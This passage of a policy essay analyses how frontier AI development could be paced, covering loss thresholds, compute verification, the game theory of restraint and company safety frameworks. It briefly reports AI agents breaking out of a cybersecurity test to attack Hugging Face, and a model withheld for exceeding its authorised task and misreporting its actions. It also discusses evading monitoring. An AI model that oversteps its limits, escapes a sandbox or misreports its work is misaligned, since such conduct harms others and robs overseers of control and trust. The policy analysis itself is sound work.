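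OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of

−ln(probability given to the token that came next),

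so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, and he expects more of them when OpenAI's figure falls to about 0.68–0.70. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes that developers agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

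A threshold based on loss avoids the worst weakness of a compute threshold because a limit of 0.70 still applies if better methods let a developer reach that loss with a sixth of the operations. A series of loss limits would also resemble Jervis's small bargains, with perhaps a few months at stake in each.

But those months could matter a great deal, because progress has become much faster. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

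Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing well at tasks such as writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores Kaplan used to show this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

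Companies could also get round a limit by making the loss look worse without weakening the model, which Kaplan thinks they could do with almost no sacrifice. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

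Even honest companies might respond to a loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier kind of training. Anthropic has thousands of environments for it, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The problem of comparing companies is easier to fix. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared set of texts.

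They support a loss limit despite its faults, as a standard that companies could improve later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not fully use. If the limit lapsed, or one company broke it, capabilities could rise quickly to near the level they would have reached without it. A thief could also give the unused discoveries to a rival. Between states, a longer-lasting limit could therefore allow a faster breakout.

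Kaplan would supplement loss with measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also calls for more attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving. For companies that all want to slow down, a set of measures would probably work better than any single number. But governments that distrust each other would have more to argue about, and they would learn nothing about a secret model, because nobody can measure a model's loss without access to it.

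### What inspectors would learn

A measurable threshold is of little use if states will not let inspectors in. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a trade-off between transparency and security, summarised in *The Manhattan Trap*, often keeps states in arms races whose cost a treaty could spare them. Inspection has to reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

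Inspectors who visit a military base to count nuclear weapons, for example, may also learn where the base is vulnerable. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how this problem varies among technologies with both civilian and military uses. They look at distinguishability, which is how easily inspectors can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, and integration, which is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to see more when uses are hard to distinguish, and they will come across more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

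| | Little integration | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | A limited inspection is enough and exposes little | A limited inspection is enough, but other secrets are close by |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Inspectors must see a lot, but little of it is sensitive | Inspectors must see a lot, and much of it is sensitive |

Arms control is most likely to succeed in the first of these four situations and least likely in the last, where general-purpose AI seems to belong. Even a chip looks the same whether a bank or an army is using it.

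*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts this about AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. The economy would not depend on a superintelligence that did not yet exist. They also think a state could protect most of its secrets with minor precautions, such as keeping the project's training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI.

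Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no economy can depend on one, but the companies most likely to build one already sell AI to much of the economy. They use many of the same chips, staff and methods for their products and research, so inspectors looking for a superintelligence project would have to examine those companies closely.

The claim that the project would be easy to distinguish depends on the project being large. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or better algorithms greatly reduced the scale required. Efficiency gains of three to six times a year are already reducing that scale. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to train across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

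Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model spends much of this stage generating answers, and chips do much the same work when they serve customers. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Katzke and Futerman's claim would fit a separate government project, like the Manhattan Project, better than it fits the companies that now lead the field.

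### What verification could detect, and how early

Cryptography might let inspectors check a computation without seeing the secrets in it. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet reliably verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect rules on how AI-enabled weapons behave to remain hard to verify even then.

In the main proposal, hardware in a data centre makes a cryptographic commitment to the code and data used in each computation. The commitment is a short string that does not reveal the data but lets the owner prove later that the data has not changed. The owner then encrypts the data and sends it to a neutral data centre that both states have built and checked. Programs there test whether the computation followed the rules and report only the test's result.

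Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Alternatively, states could put recording devices in the network between the chips. These devices would not need the most advanced manufacturing, and a focused effort might produce them in several months, but nobody knows how long installing them everywhere would take. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) presents such tools as a way to make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

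Simpler checks would help at declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes cameras to confirm that nobody removes, adds or tampers with chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies log how they use their chips and publish audited totals. In their example, pacing cuts the share of compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They say their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

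Inspectors would need to detect violations quickly. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 10,000 of them perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day and reach 10²⁶ in about four months. Inspectors who came once a month, in line with the IAEA's detection goal for separated plutonium, could catch a 10²⁶ run before it ended but would usually miss a 10²⁴ run.

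Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also ban groups of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. The draft agreement relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections to find existing chips. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a country's chips inspectors can account for, the smaller any secret project must be. But finding nearly all of them may not be enough. If a country has a million chips and inspectors find 99%, the remaining 10,000 could train a 10²⁶ model in four months.

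Smugglers have already moved restricted Nvidia chips into China, and American prosecutors brought several cases in 2025. A thousand smuggled H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. With a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six months starting a year from now, or in about one month starting two years from now. The smugglers' customers would also need the new methods, which is one reason secrecy about algorithms matters to an agreement on chips.

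*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that inspectors need the host country's agreement to enter a data centre, which may give the country time to hide a violation. The paper suggests using automatic signals of non-compliance to trigger inspections quickly.

People who work on a secret project might reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. A government might punish a whistleblower or block the message, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests giving all employees equally long meetings with inspectors to hide who had reported something. It also suggests stronger incentives, citing the $600 million in whistleblower awards that an American financial regulator reported in 2023. But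 insiders do not always come forward in time, as Iraq's long-hidden nuclear programme showed.

Detection does not have to be certain. When the American Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he told senators there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Suppose a state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is holding back, and inspectors would find a secret project in time with probability q. If they find nothing, the state should raise its estimate to

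0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − q)).

In the first assurance game, where the required trust is 2/3, inspectors need only a 25% chance of finding the project. If holding back alone would be ruinous and the required trust is 8/9, they need about an 81% chance. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, but this holds only if S, the payoff from holding back alone, is not too low.

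States have demanded stronger verification for some weapons than for others. They spent decades solving the problem of how to verify the Chemical Weapons Convention before they concluded it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without formal verification, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power will probably want checks at least as strong as those on chemical weapons.

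Even perfect detection would not stop a state from leaving the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that still had its chips might break out too fast for others to intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft agreement instead keeps the chips so people can continue using existing AI, and relies on sanctions and, if those fail, more forceful disruption.

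Verification also takes time to prepare, and Harack and colleagues think serious work would have to start one to several years ahead. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, then after two years of preparation inspectors would be looking for training runs one thirty-sixth as large as at the start.

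## Restraint when private firms build the technology

Even perfect inspection would only show a state whether its rival was keeping an agreement. To keep one, a government must be able to stop the people who do the work, and stopping them was rarely the main obstacle to nuclear restraint. Private companies helped make the first bombs, but as government contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the only legal owner of fissionable material. Some state agencies fought for their programmes, as Homi Bhabha's atomic energy commission did in India. But these agencies had no customer other than the state, and South Africa's programme had no shareholders to object when F. W. de Klerk had its bombs dismantled.

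Competing companies build most frontier AI, with money from investors and customers. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. A government that wants mutual restraint has to bind companies like these before it can promise restraint, and its rival has to believe that it can bind them.

### Two games at once

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader negotiates with foreign governments and with domestic groups, and a deal has to be acceptable to both. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a deal because it wants to, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the domestic support it needs to keep the deal.

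A rival has to allow for both kinds. Let a be the chance that a government means to keep its promise, and q the chance that any one of its n frontier firms then complies. If one racing firm is enough to make the country a racer, and the firms decide independently, the chance that the country holds back is

p = a × qⁿ.

Suppose a is 80% and q is 95%. With three firms, p is about 69%, just above the 2/3 trust required in the first assurance game. With four, p falls to about 65%, so the rival should race. Firms that face the same inspectors and penalties would tend to comply or cheat together, so the number of firms probably matters less than in this example.

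A breakdown of restraint among companies can spread to relations between states, and vice versa. If one company secretly breaks a domestic rule, the foreign government sees its rival racing, and it has little reason to care whether the company or the state is responsible. If the foreign state is racing, every company at home can argue that a limit on its research would give that state the lead. Companies that expect an agreement to collapse will keep teams and chips ready, which may look like cheating to outsiders.

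Domestic rules and international agreements can also reinforce each other. A rule that binds all domestic firms removes much of what a cautious firm would lose to the others, and an agreement with other countries addresses the firms' best objection to such a rule, which is that foreign competitors would not be bound by it.

### The game between developers

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked for or advised OpenAI at the time, gave an early account of the game between firms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues feared that these incentives would be too weak for AI, and that competition would push developers to spend less on safety than they would all prefer. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and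 each corresponds to one term of the required-trust calculation:

| Condition | Meaning for a developer | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It expects the others to cooperate | p rises |
| Shared upside | It gains more if all cooperate | R rises |
| Low exposure | It loses less if it cooperates alone | S rises |
| Low advantage | It gains less by exploiting the others | T falls |
| Shared downside | It suffers more if nobody cooperates | P falls |

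Only a higher R or a lower T can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The other three changes help once the firms are already in an assurance game.

Firms are more likely than their governments to be in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company could earn an extra $20 billion by racing while its competitors held back, but racing would add a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the country would be much better off if the company held back. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $10 billion, so racing is still profitable. Liability for the disaster would not deter it, since courts cannot collect more than the company has. A fine of more than $10 billion for racing would make racing unprofitable, provided the company was certain to be fined.

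*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a procedure for cooperation between developers. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. The developer that found the danger therefore does not fall behind its competitors. All of them resume once they have adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett consider four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty.

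An agreement between competing AI developers to slow down may be illegal in the United States, so antitrust law could stop them from solving their collective-action problem. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that this could not excuse a restraint on competition. AI developers might fare better with a narrow safety standard, but a joint limit on how good their products can become closely resembles the agreements that antitrust law exists to prevent.

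### What Anthropic has promised and what it asks of others

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development considerably, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei proposed three steps: external evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

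Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November. It proposes principles for legislation and describes some further steps that Anthropic has taken alone. Lotz (2026) summarises those steps in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Lifland (2026) quotes the legal proposals at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

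| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants for all frontier firms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun giving them employee-like access | A legal duty to do the same |
| Wait before a new model may help to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency decides |
| Holding back a model | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Government power to block training, internal use or release |
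| Limits on overall pace | None until others join | Common limits in democracies, then talks with China |

Nothing in the middle column binds Anthropic as a law would, since the company can end the experiment or the access whenever it likes. The evaluators check and report. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank. Evaluators can supply the information that players in an assurance game need, but not the punishment that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

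The voluntary steps are also small. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would raise those delays to about two months and three and a half to five months. These are medians from the project's model, with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to twelve weeks.

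The pretraining delay may have hurt Anthropic's competitive position more than it improved safety. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. A firm can evidently give up a large part of its lead without slowing the field much, so a firm deciding alone has little incentive to do so.

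Amodei thinks a cautious firm can still change its competitors' behaviour, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. In the game, S rises because caution attracts talent and business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company which races to stay ahead, to gain more influence over the others, also makes them race harder. Both effects are plausible. Amodei supports the first with recruiting anecdotes and concedes the second.

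Investors did not punish the announcement. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged the steps too small to matter.

### How the industry and its critics replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He also repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), but he made no commitment comparable to Altman's. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed too, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented (Parekh 2026, *'All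 Together Now' in AI*).

Support among the companies' staff is older and broader. On 28 July employees of frontier companies published a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary. Willison (2026) quotes the statement's own count of 1,324 employee signatories. The companies are divided internally, however. Fortune (2026) lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories, while Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued on the same day that wide access to powerful AI was itself a safeguard.

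By November OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. It argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, whereas common rules let each developer know what its competitors must do (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, ai-today.org, 2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for collective action among developers and government measures that "shift incentives".

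These statements show that the firms prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, or want to appear to. That preference fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms' requests for legal limits also suggest one. If each firm were confident that it would hold back whenever the others did, the firms would mainly need evaluators to check that all of them were holding back.

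Several critics suspect a commercial motive behind the calls for a slower pace. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepts that the calls may be sincere but argues that slowing down would also help the leading developers by giving them time to catch up with the consequences of their own models' rapid advance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the basis of a potential market of $30 trillion.

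If the critics are right, leading developers would profit from a slowdown, so it would be easier to agree on than people suggest when they call it a sacrifice. The agreement would not be much easier to keep, though, because each developer could still gain by secretly breaking it. Members of a cartel have the same incentive to secretly undercut each other, even though they all prefer a high common price to open competition. Developers that are behind would lose the most from a slowdown and have the strongest reason to refuse one.

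### Commitments that depend on competitors

The leading developers have each published a safety framework describing the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reserved the option to relax these precautions if a competitor does not take similar ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise a pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. But the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the automatic pause. Anthropic now plans to pause only if it judges that it is leading the race and that the risk is material. In explaining the change, Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments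 no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

OpenAI reserved a similar right in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI also committed to remaining more protective than the competitor. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google was blunter in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

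A player in an assurance game would promise to hold back only if others do, and Sweden made such a promise about nuclear weapons. The trouble with these clauses is that each company decides for itself whether its competitors' safeguards are adequate, often with little information about their unreleased models, and it profits from deciding that they are not. One careless developer could release all three companies from their promises.

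Anthropic's new condition is also weak because, if only the leader has to pause, its obligation ends when another company overtakes it. By Amodei's estimate, that would take a few months at most. Anthropic has itself argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation Anthropic wants. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats this passage. The newsletter post *The Voluntary Brake* concludes that the final power to stop must lie outside the firm that would benefit from continuing.

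### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes hold back alone. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's verdict. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it honestly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

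By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be a major improvement at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company's annualised revenue barely grew over the next two months, though many other things affected sales.

This restraint still cost OpenAI fairly little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and went on selling it, so it lost only the extra revenue the withheld model would have brought in. Customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts have little use for one that exceeds its instructions and hides that it did, so a company that didn't care about the wider public might have made the same choice. OpenAI also kept what it had learned, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

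Pausing training sets a firm back further, because it delays later models as well. OpenAI did this too, after the Hugging Face incident. Its August 2026 paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the slower pace to that incident and to early signs that the coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. These cases suggest that some unilateral restraint is possible despite competition. However, they concern dangers the firm had seen in its own models, and a pause that ends when the firm has fixed a fault is much shorter than the restraint that governments would have to negotiate.

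Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but thinks a private company should not make the decision. This objection is practical for a foreign government, which cannot rely on a decision that OpenAI was free to make the other way.

### What Washington can make its firms do

Governments have more control over AI companies than the companies' size suggests. Perhaps half a dozen American firms are at or near the frontier, so officials could watch them all. The firms also depend on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. The United States has already used its influence over both companies to keep chips and equipment from China.

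The US government has also acted against American developers. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In June 2026, according to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a harsher example. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence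 its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation.

A rival could conclude from the case that Washington can put heavy pressure on a leading developer, which makes involuntary defection less likely. But Washington used that pressure against a company that wanted limits, so the case gives the rival no reason to think the government itself wants restraint. In the formula above, the case raises q and may lower a.

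American controls on firms are also easy to reverse. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Companies can challenge new rules in court and fund candidates who would repeal them. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider both whether today's firms would obey an American promise and whether that promise could outlast the next election.

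### China's firms and their open models

The Chinese state faces fewer legal obstacles to restraining private firms. In November 2020 regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering many generative AI services to the public. Regulators could use the same system to refuse approval to models above some level of capability. But it applies only to public services, so Beijing would need other rules for research that a company keeps to itself.

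A government that can control individual companies may still fail to control an industry. China's leaders have spent years urging carmakers and solar manufacturers to end their price wars, with limited success, partly because local governments protect their own producers. Cities that have invested in data centres and local AI developers would similarly resist a limit on AI. But frontier firms are few enough that Beijing would probably prevail if it made the limit a priority.

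Outsiders would have more trouble believing a Chinese promise of restraint. Beijing can use the same authority to order a company to stop or to continue in secret, and Chinese courts and newspapers are less likely than American ones to expose a secret program. Roughly speaking, Americans have more reason to doubt the Chinese government's intentions, while the Chinese have more reason to doubt that the American government can deliver what it promises. Either doubt is enough to push p below the required trust.

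Each side also has to interpret what the other's companies say. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai correctly describes Anthropic's idea of a pause as conditional on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together under verification. It also treats the proposal as part of Anthropic's long effort to build an "AI safety narrative" that includes work for the American military. Chinese readers have some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei supports both talks with Beijing and firm export controls, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

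Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models, so anyone with suitable chips can run and modify them. No government can recall a model once its weights are public. Beijing could forbid the next release, but developers around the world could keep improving the last one. A state that relied on a pause by Chinese companies would therefore need limits on training everywhere, including in countries that took no part in the talks.

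Open releases also help restraint in some ways. A company that gives its model away earns less from being first, which lowers T. Foreign experts can also test the model themselves, which gives them a better idea of Chinese developers' progress than a closed product would. But they learn only about what the developers choose to publish, and a company that believed its next model would be decisive would have a strong reason to keep it private.

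## Rewards for moving first and the cost of stopping alone

A government that expects the next model to decide the race has a strong reason to build it first, and may be afraid to stop even for a few months. The more the first developer gains over the second, the stronger that reason is. This first-mover advantage raises T and lowers S.

The strongest version of this idea spread in Washington after the release of ChatGPT. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, policymakers came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance, or a "decisive strategic advantage". The last belief does not follow from the other two, because a lead of a few months lasts only if the leader can use it to pull further ahead or to stop its rival from catching up.

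### AI that speeds up AI research

The leader might pull ahead through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Companies already do this to some degree. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, the dispute is over whether fully automating the process would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects.

Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to build, and each generation speeds up research enough to halve the time the next one takes. A rival follows the same schedule six months later.

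| Month | Generations the leader has finished | Generations the rival has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 23.25 | 5 | 1 |

The rival is always six months behind, but the leader makes more and more progress in six months. If every generation took a year instead, the leader would stay half a generation ahead.

The halving might fail because faster AI researchers still have to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, but that this may make its research only about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, doubling the speed of research takes nearly four times the computing power. Better algorithms would have to make up the difference in every generation,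 though they would probably become harder to find.

The lead would also be "functionally illusory", Parrack writes, if China can steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it. Parrack notes that the leading developers are not on track to protect themselves against a state. In this example, even a leader that kept its secrets would be far ahead only briefly, and it would have to use that time to do something its rival could not reverse.

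### Weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence

Military superiority is the most obvious possible reward for moving first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could produce weapons that undo nuclear deterrence. An AI system might, for instance, find submarines and mobile missiles in sensor data, break into the networks that carry launch orders, or guide much better missile defences.

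A disarming attack has to be almost perfect. If a rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, there is only a 37% chance that none survives. At 99.9% the chance rises to 90%. A cyberattack on the command network could disable every launcher at once, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real network. States also prepare for losing central command. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed.

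Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that any single moment will offer this kind of superiority. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach different fields at different times. He argues that many of the gains will take years to become usable power, because scientific discoveries will need validation and factories will need time to make new equipment. This argument is stronger for submarines and interceptors than for software, where the steps can come very close together, as they do in the table above, and a new way of breaking into a network needs no factory.

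To gain power from AGI, a state would also have to put it to use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, examines five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control and domestic politics. The last two could leave the first state to build AGI weaker than before. The other three would make a state more powerful only if AGI did specific useful tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and the report predicts that in some cases it will not.

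### Control of markets and standards

A leader might instead try to make other countries depend on its technology. The consulting firm American Global Strategies (2026) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, warned on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated the chips, models and software other countries use, Chinese models that reflect the Communist Party's values would be built into all of it.

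Such a position could last because customers who have trained staff and built software around one supplier are reluctant to leave, and their payments help the supplier stay ahead. But an application that uses one company's model can often switch to another's with modest changes, and a business with its own copy of an open model does not depend on the developer.

The country with the best model may not have the most users. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that national power depends on deploying AI at scale, and that China may already be years ahead in this through its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. If that is right, a government could stop training stronger models for a while and still compete for most of the world's customers.

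### Diffusion and the present gap

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make the general case for this view in *Engines of Power* (2023). They study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which eventually change most of an economy. These technologies have broad but slow military effects that favour states with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Electricity is their main example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

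On this account, inventing something first is worth much less than adopting it widely, and a rival has decades to respond. The argument applies well to markets and most military uses. It is weaker for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use its new model in its own research without waiting for others to adopt it. A large first-mover advantage in AI therefore depends heavily on automated research and much less on gains to the rest of the economy.

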